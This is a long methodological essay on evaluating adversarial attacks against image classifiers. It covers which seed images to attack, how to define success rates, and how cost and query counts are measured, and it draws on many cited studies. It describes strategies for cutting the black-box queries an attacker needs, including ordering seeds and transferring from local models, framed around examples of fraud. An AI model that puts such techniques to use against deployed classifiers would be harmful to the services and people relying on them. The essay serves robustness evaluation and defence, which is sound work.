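Sometimes an evaluator has a set of altered images but not the originals. Accuracy on the altered images is easy to measure, but nobody can tell which of them the model would have classified correctly before the alteration, so the success rate on correct seeds is out of reach. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, had this problem with some of the attacks in a study of 36 vision models. They measured each model's clean accuracy on a surrogate, a set of ordinary images resembling the missing originals, and estimated

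success rate ≈ (accuracy on surrogate − accuracy on altered images) / accuracy on surrogate

If a model is right on 80% of the surrogate images and 56% of the altered ones, the estimate is 24/80, or 30%.

Zimmerli and colleagues checked the method on 19 attacks for which they had the originals, which gave 684 combinations of model and attack. The estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93.

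They attribute the error to misclassified images that the model classifies correctly after an attack. Their attacks included geometric masks and random shifts in hue or brightness. Because these attacks do not search for a particular model's mistakes, they can correct a misclassification by chance. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack fools it on 240 of those, a true success rate of 30%. If 24 of the 200 misclassified images become correct, the model is right on 584 altered images instead of 560, and the estimated success rate is (80 − 58.4)/80, or 27%. In general, if the model's accuracy on unaltered images is a and a share g of the misclassified images becomes correct, the estimate is too low by g(1 − a)/a.

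That formula assumes that the surrogate is as hard as the originals. If it is easier or harder, the estimate has a second error, which can go in either direction. For example, if the model scored 84% on the surrogate but 80% on the originals, and no images went from wrong to right, the estimate would be 33.3% when the true rate is 30%.

Zimmerli and colleagues say that the approximation still ranks the models consistently. This is plausible when success rates are far apart, as theirs were, with averages from 10.3% to nearly 50%. The ranking is less reliable when the rates are close, because the error grows as clean accuracy falls. With g at 12%, the estimate would be 1.3 points too low for a model with 90% clean accuracy and 8 points too low for one with 60%. The approximation therefore makes the less accurate model look more robust by comparison, which the success rate itself can already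 do.

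## The case for using images that all compared models classify correctly

When an evaluator filters the seeds separately for each model, the more accurate model gets more seeds, and the extra ones tend to be harder images. The success rates are then measured on different images, so a gap between them may come from the images as well as the models. Evaluators can avoid this by attacking every model on the common correct set, the images that all the models classify correctly.

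Suppose that a strong model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and a weak model 60, and that both are right on 50 of them. The same untargeted attack gives these results:

| Images | Number | Successes against the strong model | Successes against the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 50 | 15 (30%) | 20 (40%) |
| Only the strong model correct | 30 | 21 (70%) | not attacked |
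| Only the weak model correct | 10 | not attacked | 7 (70%) |
| Neither correct | 10 | not attacked | not attacked |
| Each model's own correct images | 80 and 60 | 36 of 80 (45%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |

When each model is tested on all the images it classifies correctly, the attack fools both at the same rate. On the 50 images that both classify correctly, it fools the strong model 30% of the time and the weak model 40% of the time. The rates are equal in the first comparison because images that only one model classifies correctly are easy to attack in this example, and they make up 30 of the strong model's 80 seeds but only 10 of the weak model's 60.

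### Two models in every transfer experiment

In a transfer experiment, researchers alter an image using a source model and test it on a target model. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) count a transfer only if both models classified the seed correctly, in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*.

The target must classify the seed correctly because, as with any attack, an error it already makes on the clean image can't be attributed to the attack. The source must also classify the seed correctly because many attacks stop as soon as the source gives a wrong label. If the source misclassifies the seed, such an attack returns the image unchanged. The target may well classify that image correctly, and the evaluator would then record a failed transfer even though the attack had produced no adversarial example. An attack that always runs for a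 fixed number of steps would alter the image, but the evaluator couldn't conclude that it had fooled the source, which was already wrong.

If the strong model above is the source, the weak one is the target, and the target misclassifies 10 of the 50 shared seeds after they are altered, the success rate is 20% over the seeds both models classify correctly. It is 17% over the 60 images the target classifies correctly, if the attack doesn't alter the 10 of them that the source gets wrong. It is 50% over all 100 images, because the target's 40 existing errors also count.

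Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, use all three denominators and state which one each table uses. They studied input diversity, a technique that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of an attack to make the result transfer better. It made transfer worse when the source was an adversarially trained network, one trained on altered images to resist them. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four targets, input diversity lowered the transfer success rate by an average of 10.3 percentage points over all images, but by 12.07 points over the images that each target classified correctly. For one target, ConvNeXt-B, the drops were 16.2 and 18.97 points.

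Counting all images multiplies the gap between two attacks by the target's clean accuracy, which shrinks it, and the two averages are consistent with an accuracy of about 85%. Jiang and Chen recommend counting all images for a claim about how well an attack performs, but for a claim about the models' gradients they leave out the images that the models misclassify even without an attack.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, apply the strictest filter, keeping an input only if every system under comparison handles it correctly. They ask whether an attack built against one defence also works against others of the same kind. Their success rate counts every wrong output as a success, so without the filter, errors that a target makes even without the attack would look like evidence of a shared weakness.

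They also divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target, because a low transfer rate may only mean that the target is hard to fool with any attack. If transfer works on 20% of the seeds and a direct attack works on 40%, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio is easy to interpret when both rates are measured on the same images, as they are with a common set.

Even when all the models classify a seed image correctly, their errors on the attacked version may not reflect a shared weakness, because a large alteration can spoil an image for many models at once. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore use an L∞ budget of 4/255 in their main untargeted tests, a quarter of the 16/255 common in transfer studies.

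### How quickly the set shrinks

The common correct set cannot be larger than the number of images that the least accurate model gets right. Its minimum size depends on how the errors fall. With two models of accuracy a₁ and a₂, the errors together cover at most (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂) of the images, so

a₁ + a₂ − 1 ≤ overlap ≤ the smaller of a₁ and a₂

(If the left side is negative, the minimum is zero.) For accuracies of 80% and 60%, the share of images that both models classify correctly is between 40% and 60%. It would be 48% if the errors were independent, and it is larger if the models tend to fail on the same images.

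Ozbulak and colleagues compared seven ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to ViT-L, a large vision transformer. All seven correctly classified 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images, or 38%. If their errors were independent, the networks would need a typical accuracy of about 87% to all be correct on that many images. ResNet-50, which is far from the weakest of them, reached only 76% on the sample that Prakash and colleagues drew. The seven networks must therefore make many of their mistakes on the same images. Even with this overlap, keeping only the images that all seven classified correctly removed 30,975.

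A single weak model can account for most of the images lost. If MobileNet, with 68.36% accuracy, is in the comparison, the common set cannot exceed 34,180 of the validation images, even if every other model is perfect. The filter also shrinks small samples. An evaluator who started with 1,000 random images and filtered them with the seven networks would have about 380 seeds left.

Ozbulak and colleagues used the same 19,025 images for every pair of source and target models. Filtering separately for each pair would keep more images, since each transfer involves only two models. But the 42 pairs that seven models form would then have different seeds, and differences between their results could come from the images rather than the models.

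### The hard images that drop out

The drawback of a common set is that it tests the models on easier images. In the example, the strong model classifies 80 images correctly, and the attack succeeds on 36 of them (45%). On the common set, it succeeds on 15 of 50 (30%). The common set leaves out 30 images that the weak model misclassified, on which the strong model was more vulnerable. A reader who took 30% as the attack's general success rate against the strong model would think the model safer than it is. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that their filter removes images that are hard for at least one model, and they call the result a "best-case analysis".

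The 70% in the example is invented, but there is some evidence that hard images are easier to attack. Even within their filtered set, Ozbulak and colleagues found a moderate correlation between lower model confidence in an image's original label and more successful transfers from that image. Models are probably less confident, on average, about images that other models misclassify, though the experiment did not measure this. The filter also does not make the remaining images interchangeable, since random samples of 1,000 of them differed by up to 12.5 percentage points in transfer success.

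Supporters can reply that a comparison does not need a representative sample to be fair. The attack starts from the same 50 images for both models, so a difference in seeds cannot explain its lower success rate against the strong model on those images.

Using the same images also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the common set has 1,000 images, and the attack succeeds on 300 against the strong model and 400 against the weak one, including 250 on which it succeeds against both. The 10-point gap then comes entirely from the 200 images on which the attack succeeds against only one model. The gap's standard error, the typical error due to random sampling, is about 1.4 points. It would be about 2.1 points if each model were tested on a separate random sample of 1,000 images.

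But a comparison that is fair on the shared images can still rank the models wrongly over all images, and the ranking can depend on which other models are included. For example, a second strong model might be right on the same 80 images as the first, with the attack succeeding against it on 18 of the 50 easier images and 12 of the 30 hard ones.

| | First strong model | Second strong model |
|---|---|---|
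| Success rate on the 80 images both classify correctly | 45% | 37.5% |
| Success rate on the 50 images the weak model also classifies correctly | 30% | 36% |
| Still correct under attack, out of 100 | 44 | 50 |

If the evaluator compares only the two strong models, the second does better. Adding the weak model removes the 30 hard images, and the first strong model then does better, although neither strong model has changed. A common correct set is therefore more suitable for comparing a few models of similar accuracy than for a public ranking, where each new entry could change the seed images and therefore every earlier result.

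### One list of images, a separate count for each model

An evaluator can instead fix one list of images in advance for all models and compute the attack's success rate against each model on the images that model classifies correctly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) do this on ImageNet in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They measure how often attacks with an L1 budget still succeed when the change to any single pixel value is also capped. The L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so without the cap the attacker may change a few values a lot or many values slightly.

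They picked one validation image at random from each of the 1,000 classes and used the same 1,000 images for all their ImageNet models. The results below are for one of their attacks, APGD-L1, with a budget of 20 and no cap. The numbers of successes and surviving images were calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct before attack | Successes | Success rate | Still correct, out of 1,000 |
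|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 766 | 682 | 89.03% | 84 |
| ViT-B/16 | 800 | 508 | 63.50% | 292 |
| XCiT-S12, adversarially trained | 731 | 152 | 20.79% | 579 |

Every attack and every cap in a row starts from the same seeds, so the design clearly answers the question Shirian and colleagues asked. Success rates in different rows are still measured on different images, but every figure in the last column is based on the same 1,000 images, so that column is a fair comparison of robust accuracy on the list. Adding a fourth model would not change the first three rows.

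The published counts also limit how much a common set could change the comparison. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 must both classify between 566 and 766 of the images correctly. If the common set had 766 images, the attack's success rate on it would be 89% for ResNet-50 and between 62% and 66% for ViT-B/16. If it had only 566, the order could in theory reverse, with 85% for ResNet-50 and 90% for ViT-B/16. That is very unlikely, because the two networks would have to never misclassify the same image, and the attack would have to succeed on every image that only ResNet-50 classifies correctly and fail on every image that only ViT-B/16 does.

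A more serious doubt about these two rows is whether the attack was strong enough. Against ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded on 78.75% of the seeds when no value could change by more than 32/255, but on only 63.50% without that cap. Any change that respects the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have failed on at least 122 images for which a successful change existed. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited computation given to each attack.

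Evaluators who use a fixed list of images can still compare models on the images that all the models classify correctly. If they save the result for every image, they can select this subset later for any group of models, without running another attack.

### The images from the NIPS 2017 competition

Many transfer studies use a fixed set of 1,000 images that Google Brain collected for a contest at NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers chose the images. They wanted a well-known task, so that contestants could reuse existing classifiers, but images that no one had trained on or tuned a method to. They gathered pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. Contestants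 received the 1,000 images that later studies use as a development set, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring.

This procedure selects for correct classification, because an image whose label came from a classifier and passed a human check is one that the classifier got right. If the organisers discarded the images that failed the check, that classifier labelled every image on the list correctly, and the list probably favours images that similar networks also classify correctly.

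Benchmark results in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The paper compared more than a hundred transfer attacks and used the 1,000 competition images for every model. Most of the altered images were built on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The success rate is the share of all altered images that the target mislabels, and the formula does not exclude images that the target misclassified before the attack. The table gives the rates for four attacks, from the weak basic iterative method to OPS, which had the highest average success rate among the attacks that transform the input.

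| Attack | Vision transformer (ViT) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| The same with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 90.6% | 60.9% |

The network trained to resist attacks probably misclassifies many of the images before any attack, which would explain why the weakest attack appears to work five times as well on it as on an ordinary network. If misclassified images stay misclassified under attack, a model's error rate before the attack cannot exceed its lowest figure in the table. That upper limit is 7.5% for the transformer and just under 40% for the adversarially trained network.

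ViT-B/16 misclassified 20% of the images that Shirian and colleagues drew at random from the validation set. The two vision transformers may have had different weights, but the difference in error rates suggests that the competition images are unusually easy for ordinary networks. They are close to a set that all such models classify correctly, but they may be far from one for adversarially trained models.

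Seeds that the target still misclassifies without an attack can hide most of the difference between attacks. If the adversarially trained network's error rate is 38%, the basic iterative method would succeed on only 2.7% of the seeds that the network classifies correctly and OPS on 37%, a ratio of more than 13 to 1. In the published figures the ratio is about 1.5 to 1. The ranking of attacks against any one target is the same either way.

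*SCOOTER* (2025), which presents a method for having people judge altered images, avoids the competition set partly because some of its images are misclassified before any attack. It argues that the attacked model should easily classify every original, so that attackers do not get adversarial examples "for free". Its other reasons are that some of the images have watermarks or look edited, and that all the images are the same size.

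### Seeds in other transfer benchmarks

Large comparisons tend to use a fixed list of images because the set that every model classifies correctly would be too small. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) covers 98 undefended models and 92 defended ones. It uses the whole CIFAR-10 test set and, for ImageNet, the 5,000 images from RobustBench. The ImageNet part has 102 models, and a single inaccurate one would limit the common set to the images it classifies correctly.

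*Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses 2,000 ImageNet validation images, two from each class, and reports each target's accuracy on the altered versions. It finds that images built on adversarially trained sources lower the targets' accuracy more than images built on ordinary sources. The targets' own errors cannot easily explain that result, because each target makes the same errors on the unaltered images whichever source is used. Comparisons between targets are less reliable, because a target with low clean accuracy also scores low on the altered images, even if the attack fools it no more often.

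## The case for choosing the images that are cheapest to attack

An evaluator with a fixed list of seeds usually attacks all of them and reports the average cost. An attacker who has a thousand usable images and needs ten successes can look for the ten easiest and ignore the rest. In a 2018 conference poster, *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, Suya, Evans and Tian argue that the average over randomly chosen seeds therefore overstates the cost of a few successes. Their example is medical insurance fraud, where each altered image that gets through earns the fraudster money and each query adds to the risk of detection.

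### How much the cost varies between seeds

In the poster, Suya and his co-authors used 500 CIFAR-10 pictures of cats as seeds and tried to make a black-box model label them "ship" with an L2 change of at most 3. They used two attacks that estimate the gradient through queries. ZOO makes tiny changes to individual input values and observes how the model's scores respond, which takes 256 queries per step. AutoZOOM changes many values at once in a random direction and needs two queries per step. On average, ZOO took 32,590 queries per seed and AutoZOOM took 4,263.

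AutoZOOM had a limit of 10,000 queries per seed, and roughly 180 of the 500 seeds reached it without a successful attack. Those seeds used about 1.8 million of the 2.13 million queries, or 84%.

To avoid the seeds that need the most queries, the attacker can start with the cat images to which the model already gives the highest "ship" probability. With AutoZOOM, reaching 50 successes in this order took 3.7% of the queries that a random order took. That was about 1.5 times as many as the attacker would have needed if they had known in advance how many queries each seed would take.

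Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, found a similar spread with NES, another attack that estimates gradients. On ImageNet, the tenth of the seeds that needed the fewest queries took 1,522 each, compared with an average of 14,828. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 51 and 933. These savings assume the attacker knows which seeds need the fewest queries, which a real attacker has to guess.

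### Ordering the seeds in two phases

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* starts only from images that the target model classifies correctly, so its ordering is applied after that filter and doesn't replace it. Suya and colleagues drew 1,000 seeds each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 per class, and 100 in total from ImageNet. They assume an attacker who sees all of the target model's confidence scores and has local models trained for the same task.

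In the first phase, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the local models and submits each resulting image to the target once. The attacker starts with the seeds whose images fool the most local models, and breaks ties in favor of seeds that needed fewer attack steps. If an image also fools the target, the attack on that seed has used one query.

The second phase runs a black-box attack such as AutoZOOM on the remaining seeds, starting from the images that failed to transfer. The order now depends on the target's answer to the single query already made. For an untargeted attack, the attacker computes

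loss = max(0, log f(x)ᵧ − log of the highest score among the other classes)

where f(x)ᵧ is the target's confidence in the true class y. If the true class has a confidence of 60% and the runner-up 30%, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. At 90% and 3% it is 3.4. Seeds with the lowest loss go first.

The table gives the average number of queries needed to succeed on a given share of the seeds. The CIFAR-10 results are for an untargeted attack on the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks, and the ImageNet results are for a targeted attack on an ordinary network. In the random-order rows, the attacker uses up the query limit on each failing seed before trying another.

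| Target and order | First 1% of seeds | First 2% | First 5% | First 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CIFAR-10 model, two phases | 20.4 | 54.2 | 218.2 | 826.2 |
| Robust CIFAR-10 model, random order | 24,054 | 49,372 | 125,327 | 251,917 |
| ImageNet model, two phases | 28 | 38.6 | 18,351 | 78,844 |
| ImageNet model, random order | 15,046 | 45,136 | 135,406 | 285,855 |

One per cent is ten adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet. The attack cost on ImageNet jumps after the second success because transfer worked for only about three of the 100 images, and every further success required a full black-box attack.

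Most of the reduction in queries at the top of the table comes from trying every seed once before making more queries on any of them, rather than from ranking the seeds. When Suya and colleagues submitted each CIFAR-10 image once in random order, ten successes took 100.8 queries instead of 24,054, a reduction by a factor of almost 240. Ranking reduced the number by a further factor of five. On ImageNet, ranking seems to have contributed nothing to the first success. With three transferable images among 100, an attacker who tried them in random order would reach the first after about 25 queries on average, and the ranked order took 28.

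The rule that seeds must be correctly classified also matters here, because the robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered test images. An attacker who submitted random test images unchanged would collect ten errors in about 79 queries. That is fewer than the 100.8 queries for altered images in random order, but more than the ranked attack needs.

### Where the ordering failed

Suya and colleagues also ordered seeds for the plain AutoZOOM attack, which uses no local models and starts from the original images. On the robust CIFAR-10 model, ordering by target loss reduced the number of queries needed for ten successes from 25,005 to 1,070. Scoring 1,000 seeds takes 1,000 queries, which would account for nearly all of the 1,070. On ImageNet, the first success took 32,490 queries in order of target loss and 22,178 in random order. They suspect that ImageNet models fit natural photographs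 so closely that the loss on an unaltered photograph is a poor guide to how many queries attacking it will take.

The failure may be smaller than it looks. AutoZOOM averaged 44,354 queries per adversarial example on these seeds, so a first success in random order should take about that many, but the published figure is half that, 22,178. In the other random-order figures, too, k successes take almost exactly k − ½ times the average. Measured against the full average, ordering by target loss would have saved about a quarter of the queries. The same correction would double the random-order figure for the first ImageNet success in the table above, from 15,046 queries to about 30,000, but would change the CIFAR-10 figure by only 5%.

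Even in the published figures, the loss ordering was worse only for the first success. Getting ten successes on ImageNet took 257,594 queries with the loss ordering and 421,365 without it.

### Recognising easy seeds without querying the target

An attacker might also choose seeds using only the images themselves. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) scores an image by how much texture its main object contains, and treats images with small or faint objects as easy to attack. They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way and used one model to make adversarial images meant to fool others. Compared with random choice, using only the 10% predicted to be easiest raised the average success rate by 13.39% for untargeted attacks and 6.79% for targeted ones.

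Some of the untargeted gain may come from the models' own errors. Liang and colleagues calculate success rates over all the images and do not describe removing those that the target model already misclassifies. They also argue that small, faint objects are hard to classify, so their ranking probably moves misclassified images to the front. Such errors add little to a targeted attack's success rate, which may be one reason its gain is smaller.

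In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) trained a detector that found easy-to-attack seeds better than simple measures of a model's uncertainty did. Test results in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) suggest that it may be harder to predict whether an attack on an individual image will transfer to another model.

### What one adversarial example costs

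Two averages give very different pictures of an attack that often fails. Queries per seed is the total number of queries divided by the number of seeds attacked. Queries per adversarial example is the same total divided by the number of successes, so

queries per adversarial example = queries per seed / s

where s is the success rate on correct seeds. Suya and colleagues use the second as their main measure. When AutoZOOM attacked an MNIST model trained to resist attacks, it used 3,755 queries per seed and succeeded on 7.5% of the seeds. Each adversarial example therefore cost about 50,100 queries. NES used 3,901 queries per seed, only 4% more, but it succeeded on just 4.7%, and each of its examples cost 83,881 queries.

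Many papers report a third average, taken over the successful attacks alone. If m is that average and B is the query limit at which the attack gives up, then

queries per seed = s·m + (1 − s)·B

With the limit of 4,000 that Suya and colleagues set for MNIST, m comes to about 730 for AutoZOOM on the robust model. For the ordinary MNIST model, where AutoZOOM succeeded on 91.3% of the seeds, m is about 1,230. The robust model looks cheaper to attack by this measure, although each adversarial example against it cost about 30 times as much. (The attack on the ordinary model was also targeted, which is normally harder.)

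The average query count over successes can also rank the worse of two attacks first. In this invented example, both attacks are run on the same 50 easy and 50 hard seeds and stop after 4,000 queries if they haven't succeeded.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy seeds | 50 successes at 200 queries each | 50 successes at 400 queries each |
| Hard seeds | 40 successes at 2,000 queries each, 10 failures | 50 failures |
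| Average over successes | 1,000 | 400 |
| Queries per seed | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| Queries per adversarial example | 1,444 | 4,400 |

Attack B needs twice as many queries as attack A on the easy seeds and never succeeds on a hard one. B still has the lower average query count over successes, because that average excludes its failures on the hard seeds but includes A's successes there, which take many queries.

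*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports the average over successes alongside the failure rate, so a reader who knows the query limit can work out the other two. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the average over successes in the main paper and adds a second set of results in which each failure counts as 10,000 queries. *GRAPE* (2026) also counts each failed attack as using the full budget.

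If each failed run is counted as using the full query limit, the result depends on where the evaluator sets that limit. *Blacklight* (2020) found that, for some attacks, most of the runs still unfinished after 100,000 queries remained unfinished after 200,000 or 300,000. Tripling the limit in such a case nearly triples the total queries counted for failed runs and adds few successes. At lower limits, extra queries can be worthwhile. When Suya and colleagues doubled AutoZOOM's limit from 2,000 to 4,000 queries, the attack found 17.2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% more on MNIST. A curve of successes against queries avoids the problem, and *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) plots one because a few images that need many queries can dominate an average.

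The same paper quotes a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image-recognition service. At that price, an adversarial example against the robust MNIST model would cost about $75. Ten examples against the robust CIFAR-10 model would cost $36 in random order and $0.03 in the two-phase order. Attackers may also have reasons besides money to limit their queries, and more reason to avoid some queries than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) presents attacks designed for the latter case.

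### What the cheapest seeds leave out

A defender cannot infer how many images are at risk from the number of queries needed to attack the ten easiest seeds. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that an attack called BASES succeeded on 81.08% of seeds against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 2.56% against a robust one, even with four times the budget. At those rates, 1,000 seeds would yield about 811 successes against the ordinary model and 26 against the robust one. An attacker who needs ten successes could get them against either model. If ten seeds succeeded on the first query against each, the query counts for the ten easiest seeds would be identical, so they are a poor basis for comparing defences.

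The result also depends on the size of the pool. Ten successes from 100 ImageNet seeds took 78,844 queries in the two-phase order. If a pool of 1,000 seeds had the same mix of easy and hard images, ten successes would be only the first 1% and would take roughly 280 queries against the same model with the same attack. The attacker's local models matter as well. With robust local models in place of ordinary ones, the first ten successes on the robust CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 queries instead of 20.4.

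Some attackers also can't choose their seeds. In *USENIX Security 2020*, an online summary of their paper, Suya and colleagues state the condition that all seeds must be equally valuable to the adversary. The pirate who wants to stream one particular boxing match has only one candidate.

An evaluator can focus on the images that are easiest to attack and still include the rest in the results. The attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) gradually drops images whose loss suggests that they are hard to attack, and uses the remaining steps on the others. If the evaluator counts the dropped images as correctly classified, the measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true value.

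### When one success is enough

Some harms need only one success, and for these the average number of queries per adversarial example is the wrong measure for the defender too. A fraudster with 100 suitable scans may need only one to pass. Adversarial examples against the robust MNIST model took about 50,000 queries each on average, but 3.1% of the altered images made on local models fooled it at the first attempt. An attacker who submitted one such image per seed would expect a success after about 32 queries, and with 100 seeds would have a 96% chance of at least one. The attacker would not have to rank the seeds, but would need a large enough pool and the freedom to abandon a seed after one failure.

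A defender facing such an attacker needs to know how much effort the first success takes from a pool of realistic size, while someone who must protect every image needs to know robust accuracy. An evaluator can measure both in one experiment by attacking the whole pool and publishing the effort and outcome for each seed.

### The 2023 review of black-box evaluations

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 black-box attacks. Three of its authors also wrote *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, but *SoK* makes no recommendation about which seeds to use. It criticises evaluations for ignoring how success varies across examples. It also calls for better criteria for choosing which altered version of an image to submit, not which image to start from. It formally recommends running attacks until the success rate stops rising, comparing them by the resources they take to run, such as time, and including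 harder settings such as targeted attacks and robust models.

The reviewers ran their own tests on 100 ImageNet images, drawn at random from those that every tested model classified correctly, without favoring images that were easier to attack. They required correct classification so that two definitions of a successful attack would agree: the model's prediction differs from the true label, or it differs from the model's original prediction.

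They found that the first query of the Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search, fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on about 35% of the seeds. That query only adds random noise, before the attack has any feedback from the model. An attacker free to choose among such seeds would need about three queries per success without using the search at all, so comparing attacks on the easiest third of seeds could not distinguish a sophisticated attack from random noise.

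## Whether to spend computation on stronger attacks or on more images

Xu and colleagues used only 100 seeds per dataset because some of their attacks took too long to run on every image. A faster attack could have covered many more images in the same time. An evaluator with limited computer time has to choose between running stronger attacks and testing more images. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a better one would find, while a small sample may differ by chance from the images it was drawn from.

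### What the attacks cost in 2017

Xu and colleagues timed each attack on one computer with a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. The table covers six of their nine ImageNet attacks. The last column is the time per image multiplied by 34,180, the number of validation images that MobileNet classifies correctly. The three Carlini-Wagner attacks shown target the least likely class.

| Attack on MobileNet | Success rate | Seconds per image | 100 seeds | 34,180 images |
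|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99% | 0.02 | 2 seconds | 11 minutes |
| BIM | 100% | 0.2 | 20 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 97% | 29.1 | 49 minutes | 11.5 days |
| DeepFool | 89% | 60.2 | 1.7 hours | 24 days |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 99% | 269 | 7.5 hours | 106 days |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 100% | 979 | 27 hours | 387 days |

DeepFool is an untargeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 change by treating the network as roughly linear at each step. The L0 attack is the slowest because it runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it fixes the values of the pixels that matter least, and it stops when too few pixels are left for the L2 attack to succeed. On ImageNet, this took 34 times as long as the L2 attack alone.

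The nine ImageNet attacks together took about 36 minutes per seed. At that rate, 100 seeds take two and a half days, and all 34,180 images would take 861 days. Covering every correctly classified test image would have taken 141 days with the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks and 28 days with the ten MNIST attacks.

The two L0 attacks used 73% of the computing time on ImageNet, whereas FGSM and BIM could have covered all 34,180 images in about two hours. Giving every attack the same 100 seeds made the attacks comparable, but it limited the fast ones to a much smaller sample than they could have handled.

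These times are out of date. A card ten times as fast would cut the 387 days to 39, and an evaluator can also divide the images among several cards, because the attack on one image does not depend on the others. Larger models, however, take longer to attack. An evaluator can measure computation independently of the hardware by counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes the class scores, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Carlini and Wagner's search, with 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, needs about 400,000 passes for one image and one target label.

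The extra time did not always produce more successes. BIM fooled MobileNet on every ImageNet seed in 0.2 seconds, so no slower attack could have raised the success rate. The slower attacks served other purposes, such as forcing a chosen label or changing about 0.5% of the pixels instead of 98%. An evaluator who only wanted to know how many images the model would misclassify after a small L∞ change did not need them. On MNIST, the extra time did help. The L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack took about 5,000 times as long as BIM but also succeeded on the 9% of seeds where BIM failed.

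### When each error dominates

Suppose the evaluator wants to know the success rate that the best available attack would reach on a large pool of seeds. If a weaker attack falls short of that rate by b, and the evaluator runs it on n seeds drawn at random, the typical error of the result is

error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate of the attack actually used. The second term is the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The shortfall b stays the same however many images the evaluator adds.

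In this invented example, the strong attack takes 100 seconds per seed and succeeds on 80% of seeds. The weak attack takes one second per seed.

| Time available | Weak attack's success rate | Seeds, weak and strong | Typical error, weak attack | Typical error, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 70% | 10,000 and 100 | 10.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 seconds | 78% | 10,000 and 100 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
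| 1,000 seconds | 70% | 1,000 and 10 | 10.1 points | 12.6 points |

In the first row, the strong attack is the better choice because the weak one falls ten points short. In the second row, the weak attack falls only two points short, and its larger sample makes it the better choice. In the third row, there is time for only ten strong attacks, and ten seeds are too few to correct even a ten-point shortfall.

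The strong attack's sampling error equals the weak attack's shortfall, b, when the number of seeds is n = s(1 − s)/b², where s is the strong attack's success rate. If s is 80%, n is 16 for a shortfall of ten points, 400 for two points and 1,600 for one. An evaluator who suspects that a fast attack has a large shortfall can therefore check by running a slow attack on a few dozen seeds.

Sampling error is also easier to detect, because a reader can estimate it from the number of seeds, while a weak attack's success rate doesn't show what the attack missed. These misses always make the model look more robust than it is, whereas sampling error can make it look either more or less robust.

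### How much a single attack can miss

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, measured this shortfall on many published defences. Their method, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any one of them succeeds:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and takes 100 steps.
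- Targeted APGD aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, with 100 steps for each. Its loss divides the gap between the true class and the target by a difference between other class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect it.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest successful change, again with nine targets and 100 steps for each.
- Square Attack, the black-box method based on random search, makes up to 5,000 queries.

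The settings are the same for every model. Croce and Hein also report the result of each attack alone on the whole test set, which shows what an evaluator would have concluded from a test that used less computation. The table gives robust accuracy for four defended CIFAR-10 networks, named after the researchers who built them, under L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The last column applies the formula for n to the gap between the two results.

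| Network | APGD-CE alone | AutoAttack | Gap | Images at which sampling error equals the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.04% | 0.71 points | about 4,900 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.53% | 2.21 points | about 490 |
| Pang and colleagues | 57.07% | 43.48% | 13.59 points | 13 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 36.45% | 34.95 points | 2 |

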